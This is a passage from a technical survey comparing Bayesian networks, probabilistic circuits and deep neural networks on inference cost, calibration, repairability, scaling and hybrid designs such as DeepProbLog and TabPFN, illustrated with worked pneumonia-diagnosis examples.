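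These results concern the worst case, and the shape of the graph largely determines whether a particular network is manageable. Each time variable elimination removes a variable, it creates a table over that variable's remaining neighbors. The treewidth is the largest number of neighbors at any step, under the best elimination order. (In a Bayesian network, one first connects all the parents of each variable, because they share a table.) A tree has a treewidth of 1. A 30-by-30 pixel grid has a treewidth of 30, which means a table with about a billion entries if each pixel has two possible values.

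If the treewidth stays below a fixed limit, inference takes time proportional to the size of the network. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag proved in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* that, under a standard assumption about how hard 3-SAT is, no algorithm that accepts arbitrary probability tables can be efficient on networks with large treewidth. A faster method has to exploit something special in the tables, such as the many zeros in a rule like "a shadow appears if either cause is present".

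### Probabilistic circuits

A probabilistic circuit avoids hard inference by allowing only models in which it is easy. It is a network of three kinds of node. Input nodes hold simple distributions, usually over one variable. Product nodes multiply their inputs, and sum nodes take weighted averages. A circuit for pneumonia and cough computes

0.1 × [pneumonia] × C₀.₈ + 0.9 × [no pneumonia] × C₀.₂

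where each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and C₀.₈ and C₀.₂ are distributions in which a cough has probability 0.8 and 0.2. To ignore a variable, we set all its input nodes to 1. Ignoring pneumonia gives the overall probability of a cough, 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26. One pass through the circuit is enough, so the time is proportional to the number of edges.

This works only if the circuit has the right structure:

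- Decomposability means that the inputs of a product node share no variables. The sum over all values then splits into separate sums. If two inputs both gave 0.5 to each value of the same variable, their product would sum to 0.5, but multiplying their separate sums would give 1.
- Smoothness means that all the inputs of a sum node cover the same variables.
- Determinism means that at most one input of a sum node is nonzero for any complete case. Marginals don't require it, but together with decomposability it lets one pass find the most probable combination of values.

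Peharz notes that a circuit under these constraints can represent any distribution, but some distributions with a compact graphical model need an exponentially large circuit. The answers are also exact only for fixed weights. Averaging over uncertain weights, as a Bayesian neural network does, is generally intractable unless the circuit is also deterministic.

#### How far circuits scale

Many probabilistic circuits for text are hidden Markov models, in which a chain of hidden states produces one character or word at a time. With h possible states, each step takes h² operations. Zhang, Dang and colleagues (*Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices*, 2025) replaced the full table of transitions with two sparse ones, which need about 2h^1.5 operations. With 262,144 states, that is 256 times fewer operations. This let them increase the number of states from 32,768 to 524,288, which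 reduced the loss on text from 1.69 to 1.57 bits per character. On news sentences, perplexity fell from 321 to 190, though a diffusion model from 2024 had reached about 40.

Adding states brings diminishing returns. When a single hidden variable with h states links two parts of an image, those parts can share at most log₂ h bits of information. Shao and Liu (2026), in *Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic Circuits*, measured how much of this capacity circuits use on small photographs. Doubling the number of states raises the limit by 1 bit, but it increased the learned dependence by only 0.23 bits on average. With 2,048 states, the limit was 11 bits and the circuits had learned 3.62 bits of dependence, while the photographs contained an estimated 8.37 bits or more. Training, not only circuit size, therefore seems to limit these models. Shao and Liu proved that hidden states that start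 out identical stay identical under standard training, and they improved the final results by measuring early in training which starting values were promising.

In *The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) also point out that a circuit predicts the next word by averaging distributions, so if none of them gives a word a probability above 0.6, the average can't give it 0.9. Adding logits avoids this limit and improved the predictions considerably, but it requires softmax, an operation that circuits don't allow.

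The other obstacle is that most large circuits combine their variables in the same tree for every text. Zhao and colleagues tested two trees on artificial data in which tokens depended on either nearby or distant ones. The loss was about 3.15 with the matching tree, close to a Transformer's 3.02, but about 6.29 with the wrong one. Joining circuits with different trees under one sum node keeps marginals exact. This lowered the loss from 6.22 to 5.43 on a mixture of both kinds of data, but brought no improvement on real newspaper text.

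### Repairing a graphical model

When a Bayesian network has the wrong probability for a cause, a developer can often correct it by changing one table. Suppose the hospital starts cleaning its plates daily, and only 1% are now dirty. Updating that number raises the probability of pneumonia given a shadow from 0.53 to 0.1/0.109 = 0.92. The overall rates of pneumonia and cough stay the same, because neither depends on the plate. The developer doesn't need to retrain the network, and anyone can see what changed.

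Markov random fields are less convenient because their factors are not probabilities, and changing one factor can affect the probabilities of variables in every direction. In the row of three pixels, each pixel has a 0.5 chance of being tumor. Adding a factor that favors tumor by 9 to 1 at the first pixel raises the third pixel's chance of being tumor to 0.6.

A new table can't correct a wrong independence assumption. Suppose the hospital uses an old portable scanner for its sickest patients, so that half of those with pneumonia are scanned with a dirty plate, although the overall rate of dirty plates is still 10%. Then half of the patients scanned with a dirty plate have pneumonia. Given a shadow and a dirty plate, the network still outputs a 0.1 probability of pneumonia, even if the separate table for each cause is correct. The developer has to add an edge from pneumonia to the plate and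 replace the plate's single probability with two, 0.5 for patients with pneumonia and 0.056 for the others.

The edge between pneumonia and dirty plates fits the data but misdescribes the cause, because pneumonia doesn't make plates dirty. The hidden variable linking them is the choice of scanner, so the edge will be wrong if the hospital retires the portable scanner. Leaving out a hidden variable can also require many more edges. A model of one disease with ten yes-or-no symptoms needs 21 numbers, but a model of the symptoms alone may need up to 1,023, because without the disease variable all the symptoms are related to each other. Including the hidden variable makes training harder, because nobody has recorded its values and training has to infer them.

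Estimates of different tables can also depend on each other. If the hospital recorded shadows but not their causes, the developer could not tell a model with pneumonia at 0.05 and dirty plates at 0.147 from one with both at 0.1, because both predict the right share of shadows, 0.19. If an audit then finds that the true rate of pneumonia is 0.1 and the developer corrects only that number in the first model, the predicted share of shadows rises to 0.23, and the probability of pneumonia given a shadow becomes 0.43 when it should be 0.53. The two original errors had offset each other in the predicted share of shadows, so the developer has to estimate both tables again. Such questions arose early with belief networks for expert systems, and Valtorta (1992) already treated the refinement of these networks as a problem in computational complexity.

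Large circuits are harder to repair by hand because their hidden states have no names and a single weight can affect many predictions. *Geometry-Aware Probabilistic Circuits via Voronoi Tessellations* (Sidheekh and Natarajan, 2026) divides the input space into regions, each with its own part of the circuit. Sidheekh and Natarajan suggest that developers could edit one part without retraining the rest, but their experiments measure how well the circuits fit data and do not test such edits.

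## Deep networks and graphical models compared and combined

A deep network and a Bayesian network can both output the probability of pneumonia, but they learn it in different ways. An ordinary classifier uses discriminative learning, which means it learns only the probability of the label given the inputs. Generative learning fits a joint distribution over the inputs and the label, then uses Bayes' theorem to calculate that probability. Few experiments compare deep networks directly with graphical models, so several common claims about their differences are based on argument or on much simpler models.

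### Accuracy and the need for data

*On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) compares two simple classifiers, naive Bayes and logistic regression. Naive Bayes is a Bayesian network in which the label is the only parent of every feature, so the features are independent once we know the label. Logistic regression converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability, like a neural network without hidden layers. Both separate two classes with a flat boundary.

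With unlimited data, logistic regression does at least as well as naive Bayes, because it can find the best flat boundary even if the features are not independent. But naive Bayes can need far fewer examples. It estimates each probability separately by counting, and the chance of a bad estimate falls exponentially as examples accumulate. A standard bound shows that, for 100 yes-or-no features, about 450 examples of each class are enough to get every estimate within 0.1 of the truth with 95% confidence. For 10,000 features, about 680 are enough. Logistic regression may need examples in proportion to the number of features.

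Experiments on 15 data sets largely matched the theory. Naive Bayes tended to do better with little training data, and logistic regression usually caught up or overtook it as the training set grew. The early advantage comes from naive Bayes's strong independence assumption. Ng and Jordan note that a generative classifier can't learn much faster than logistic regression if it also estimates how every pair of features varies together. They didn't test deep networks.

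Shen, Wu and colleagues (2019) made a rare direct comparison on raw images in *Probabilistic Discriminative Learning with Layered Graphical Models*. They built Markov random fields with layers and connections like those of small neural networks, and trained both on grayscale pictures of handwritten digits and clothing. In some tests they hid 30% or 70% of the pixels at random. The graphical model treated the hidden pixels as unobserved variables, while the neural network received medium gray in their place. The table gives the accuracy of models in which each unit connects to a small patch of the layer before it.

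| Images | Pixels visible | Graphical model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 100% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| Digits | 70% | 98.4% | 98.5% |
| Digits | 30% | 95.6% | 95.2% |
| Clothing | 100% | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| Clothing | 70% | 88.2% | 88.1% |
| Clothing | 30% | 83.0% | 83.2% |

When all the patches in a layer shared one set of weights, as in a convolutional network, the graphical model was usually slightly less accurate than the neural network, by up to 1.6 percentage points. Its treatment of missing pixels therefore brought no clear gain in accuracy, although unlike the neural network it produced probabilities for those pixels. The inference was approximate because these graphs have many loops. The images were tiny, so the results may not apply to large photographs.

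### Precise answers from a wrong model

Exact inference correctly calculates the probability a model implies, but that probability can be wrong if the model is wrong. Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia, and a cough is present in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of those without it. The probability of pneumonia given a cough is then 0.31. Suppose the hospital records the same cough three times, in the nurse's notes, the doctor's notes and a questionnaire. Naive Bayes treats the three entries as independent evidence, so it calculates the probability as (0.1 × 0.8³) / (0.1 × 0.8³ + 0.9 × 0.2³) = 0.88. For a patient without a cough, counting the same evidence three times lowers the probability from 0.027 to 0.002. Logistic regression can avoid this error by giving each entry a third of the weight it would give a single entry.

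Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana observed this pattern on real data in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (2005). They trained ten kinds of model on eight two-class tasks, with 4,000 examples per task. Naive Bayes pushed its probabilities toward 0 and 1. The small neural networks of the time were well calibrated, and correction seemed to help them a little on only one of the eight tasks. The results somewhat overstate each method's calibration because they show only its best-calibrated version. The neural network results also don't extend to the deeper networks of 2017, which Guo and colleagues found to be poorly calibrated.

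Held-out data can correct naive Bayes's probabilities too. *Obtaining Calibrated Probability Estimates from Decision Trees and Naive Bayesian Classifiers* reports that binning improved them significantly. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that isotonic regression worked better for naive Bayes than fitting an S-shaped curve, which has the wrong shape for this kind of error. But each correction applies to only one question. Correcting the probability of pneumonia given the full record does not correct the same model's probability of a cough given the other entries.

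In *Deep Probabilistic Graphical Modeling*, Dieng (2020) argues that deep learning is flexible but lacks the interpretability and calibration of graphical models. However, some graphical models, such as naive Bayes, are often poorly calibrated too.

### Overconfident circuits

Probabilistic circuits allow exact inference, but they can be overconfident, as neural networks can. Ventola, Braun and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Probabilistic Circuits That Know What They Don't Know*, contrary to what researchers had generally assumed. They trained a circuit to classify photographs of house numbers and flagged an image as unfamiliar if the entropy of the prediction was above a threshold. With the threshold set to accept 95% of new house numbers, the circuit flagged only 24% of the photographs from LSUN, a collection of scenes.

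Bayes' theorem shows how this can happen. Suppose an image of a bedroom has a density of e⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰ under the circuit's model of the digit 3 and e⁻⁵⁰¹⁰ under its model of the digit 8, and both digits are equally common. Both densities are negligible, but their ratio gives the digit 3 a probability of 0.99995. Rejecting low-density images does not reliably prevent this, because generative models sometimes give unfamiliar images a higher density than familiar ones.

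The remedy adapts Monte Carlo dropout. In a neural network, dropout requires many runs, but a circuit's structure makes it possible to calculate the mean and variance in one pass. If a sum node keeps each input with probability q, and the inputs are independent, then

mean = q Σᵢ wᵢmᵢ

variance = q Σᵢ wᵢ² [vᵢ + (1 − q)mᵢ²]

where wᵢ, mᵢ and vᵢ are the weight, mean and variance of input i. For example, take two inputs with weights of 0.5, no variance of their own and a 10% dropout rate. If both inputs are 0.5, the node has a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.106. If they are 0.8 and 0.2, the mean is the same but the standard deviation is 0.124, because the result depends more heavily on one input.

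The table summarizes how well each model flagged three collections of unfamiliar images across all thresholds, with higher scores being better.

| Model | CIFAR-100 | CINIC | LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 29.3 | 29.9 | 30.3 |
| Circuit with one-pass dropout | 64.6 | 66.1 | 81.8 |
| Circuit with 100 dropout runs | 68.5 | 70.0 | 84.9 |
| Fully connected neural network | 56.0 | 58.1 | 55.9 |
| The same network with 100 dropout runs | 80.8 | 95.9 | 80.5 |

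These scores ignore false alarms, but one-pass dropout reduced those too. At a middle threshold, the circuit with dropout rejected 13.2% of the house numbers and missed 10.2% of the LSUN images. Without dropout, its best balance was around 28.7% and 21.8%. Despite the circuits' exact inference, the fully connected network scored higher without dropout, and with dropout it scored higher on two of the three collections. The developer still has to choose the dropout rate.

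### Explanations and causes

A Bayesian network's tables show how it reached an answer, whereas explaining a deep network's answer requires separate methods. This argument is based on how the models work, not on measurements of how well people understand them. It is weaker for large graphical models with unnamed hidden variables.

Data often fit a Bayesian network equally well with an arrow pointing in either direction, so an arrow does not necessarily represent a cause. In the cough example, an arrow from pneumonia to cough gives the same joint distribution as an arrow from cough to pneumonia if the second graph uses a 26% probability of a cough, and a probability of pneumonia of 31% with a cough and 2.7% without. If the arrows do represent causes, the graphs give different predictions for a drug that stopped everyone coughing. Under the first, 10% of patients would still have pneumonia,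 and under the second, 2.7% would.

Medical knowledge or an experiment can settle this, but no amount of data about coughs and pneumonia in untreated patients can. People can record the answer in a graph, but not in an ordinary classifier. A classifier trained on untreated patients would output 0.027 for a patient whose cough the drug had suppressed.

### Reading a network as a graphical model

A feed-forward network, in which information passes only from earlier layers to later ones, can be read as a graphical model. *A Chain Graph Interpretation of Real-World Neural Networks* (Shen and Cremers, 2020) treats each unit as a random variable whose distribution depends on the layers that feed into it. The joint distribution of these variables given the input is the product of their individual distributions. A softmax layer becomes a variable with several possible values. A sigmoid unit, which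 outputs s(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), becomes a variable that is 1 with probability s(z) and 0 otherwise.

Exact inference would average over every combination of hidden values. The ordinary computation instead replaces each hidden variable with its average, which is accurate only if the weights are small or the function is nearly linear. Suppose a hidden variable h is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the probability of pneumonia is s(8h − 2). The exact answer is the average of s(−2) = 0.12 and s(6) = 1.00, which is 0.56. Using the average h = 0.5 instead gives s(2) = 0.88. If the weights were ten times smaller, making the formula s(0.8h − 0.2), both methods would give 0.55.

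This reading connects the two fields; for instance, dropout corresponds to adding random variables that switch units off. But the reading doesn't give a network the main advantages of a graphical model. The graph describes the other layers given the input, not the input itself, so it can't be used to fill in missing pixels or measure how unusual an image is. The hidden variables still have no names. An older reading avoids the approximation by treating the hidden units as variables with no randomness, but Shen and Cremers call that a degenerate case. The older reading adds little, since we could draw any calculation as a graph in the same way.

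### Combining the two

#### Networks that supply probabilities to a graph

A neural network can turn raw inputs into probabilities for a few named variables, and a graph or a set of rules can then combine those probabilities. Suppose a network reads two handwritten digits, giving the first a 0.9 chance of being 3 and a 0.1 chance of being 8, and the second a 0.8 chance of being 5 and a 0.2 chance of being 6. If the readings are independent, the sum is 8 with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. DeepProbLog uses rules in this way, and can learn to read digits from pairs of images labeled only with their sum.

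This combination keeps the network's ability to use raw images and the graph's explicit reasoning. A person can check how the digits led to the sum, but not how the network read them. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) warn in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that the network may also learn the wrong meanings. If the only rule is that the first two digits must add up to a third unknown digit, the network can satisfy it by reading every image as 0. A driving system that must stop for red lights and pedestrians may learn to classify pedestrians as red lights. It would still stop when it should, but if someone reused it in an emergency vehicle that may cross red lights, it might not stop for pedestrians.

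A network can also supply the weights of a probabilistic circuit. Peharz describes circuits that model a set of outputs, such as diseases, using weights that depend on an input, such as an image. Inference about the outputs is exact for each image, so the circuit can calculate the probability of one disease given another. The network still needs the whole image because the circuit doesn't model the pixels.

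#### Variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder, the kind of model that CLUE searches with, is also a graphical model, with an arrow from hidden variables z to the data x. The decoder supplies p(x | z), and the encoder outputs q(z | x), an approximation to the usually intractable posterior over z. Chang (2021), in *Probabilistic Deep Learning with Probabilistic Neural Networks and Deep Probabilistic Models*, gives the quantity that training maximizes:

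E_q[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps the encoder's output close to the prior. The result is a lower bound on log p(x).

This design keeps a joint distribution, so it can learn from unlabeled data and generate new examples, and it gains the flexibility of deep networks. But it gives up exact inference, and the hidden variables may have no clear meaning. They can also become useless, which Dieng calls latent variable collapse. If the decoder is powerful enough to model the data without z, the encoder can output the prior for every input, which makes the second term zero but leaves z with no information about x.

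#### Networks that output Bayesian predictions

A prior-data fitted network learns to make Bayesian predictions without calculating a posterior for each new data set. Its training repeats three steps:

1. Draw a random rule from a prior over rules that could generate data.
2. Use the rule to generate a data set, and hide the label of one case.
3. Predict the hidden label from the rest of the data, and adjust the network to lower the negative log likelihood.

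The best output is the average of all the rules' predictions, weighted by the rules' posterior probabilities. For example, suppose each rule is a coin, and every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After three heads in four flips, the probability of another head is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 0.67. A network trained on enough of these simulated coins would output about 0.67. It would still output about 0.67 if nearly all real coins were fair, even though the right answer would then be close to 0.5.

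TabPFN applies this method to tables of data. *TabClustPFN* (2026) reports that TabPFN was trained on about 130 million artificial data sets from structural causal models, which are graphs with an equation for each variable. Graphical models therefore shape what TabPFN learns, but it makes predictions with an ordinary forward pass.

Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a version of TabPFN for tables with up to a million rows. The model ranked first on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 data sets, and on a benchmark that applies proper scoring rules to predicted distributions. More conventional neural networks, once tuned, still did best on large tables and on tests with later data or new groups, such as patients from a new hospital. The main competitors were neural networks and boosted trees, so these results don't compare TabPFN with graphical models.

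*Coarse composition suffices* (2026), a study of antimicrobial peptides, describes TabPFN's probabilities as "calibrated by construction". That would be true only if the artificial data used to train the network matched the real task and the network's output were optimal. In *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) separate three sources of error: too few examples in the data set, differences between the real task and the training tasks, and the network's failure to produce the correct Bayesian answer.

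To measure the last of these, they used artificial tasks for which a slow sampling method could closely approximate the correct answer. The network came very close to that answer, with small gaps mainly for data set sizes that were rare in training. Separately trained networks also gave somewhat different answers, even when they were larger. Averaging several networks consistently improved predictions, although no ensemble can correct an error that all its members share.

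These networks keep the Bayesian average over many possible rules and make it fast to compute. They do not produce an explicit posterior over the rules, as *TabCUQ* (2026) notes, so nobody can inspect or edit the rule behind a prediction. Training on causal simulations alone doesn't make the predictions causal. The network learns to predict the effect of a drug only if its training includes questions about interventions. *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) also stresses that the prior must cover as wide a range of cases as possible.

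#### Language models that use a probabilistic model

A language model could translate a doctor's notes into observations for a Bayesian network, which would calculate the diagnosis. In the previous section's example, pneumonia and a dirty scanner plate were the only causes of a shadow. If the notes report a shadow, a cough and a clean plate, pneumonia is certain. If the language model misreads the notes and enters a dirty plate, the network's inference is still exact, but the probability of pneumonia becomes 0.31.

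Combining the two keeps the probabilities consistent and lets people check the calculation, while the language model handles ordinary text. If the language model also writes the graph and tables, it can introduce errors there too. Marra and colleagues point to successful systems that combine neural networks with logical tools, such as AlphaProof in formal mathematics. But success in mathematics is weak evidence that language models can build accurate probabilistic models, because a proof checker can reject an invalid proof, while no similar program can check whether 10% is the right share of dirty plates.

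### Claims about scale

Marra and colleagues wrote their assessment after an October 2026 workshop on neurosymbolic methods, which combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning such as explicit rules. They reject the claim that these systems and probabilistic circuits cannot scale, because the computation needed depends on the problem, the representation and the accuracy required. Circuits run fast once built, but converting a set of rules into a circuit can produce an exponentially large one. Graphics processors speed up the finished circuit but do not reduce its size.

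Some approximation methods calculate upper and lower bounds on a probability and tighten them until time runs out. If a decision requires a probability above 0.5, the program can stop once the lower bound passes 0.5.

Another method, pseudolikelihood, trains a graphical model to predict each variable from all the others. For a protein with 1,000 positions and 20 possible amino acids at each, the exact normalization constant is a sum over 20¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, while pseudolikelihood needs only 1,000 sums of 20 terms. Marra and colleagues cite a protein-design system that trains this way on samples with several thousand interacting amino acids. Approximate training can reduce accuracy, and finding the best protein can still be hard.

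The protein system is a good counterexample to the claim that no neurosymbolic system can scale. But the assessment is a perspective by researchers in the field, not a new experiment, and it doesn't show that hybrids can match large neural networks on general text or images. Circuits have also become faster. Peharz reports that an early version ran about 50 times slower than a comparable neural network, and a later design about 5 times slower. But a gap in quality remains, since the circuits in the previous section predicted text much less well than a neural model from 2024.

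### Tasks that suit each approach

The case for deep networks is strongest when the inputs are images or text, examples are plentiful, and the prediction task stays the same. Nobody has to specify which pixels or words depend on each other, and training can find useful features that a person would miss.

Graphical models are most attractive when people understand the main dependencies, data are scarce and the questions put to the model change. A clinic with 20 optional tests could face about a million combinations of missing results. One joint model can handle all of them without retraining if its assumptions hold and it includes the reasons for skipping a test. A neural network can also train on examples with missing tests, but it may have seen few or no examples of a particular combination.

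Hybrids suit tasks with both raw data and firm requirements, such as designing a protein with a fixed electric charge. On ordinary tabular data, TabPFN has the best measured results, but a hospital that needs to state and revise its causal assumptions has good reason to use an explicit graph.
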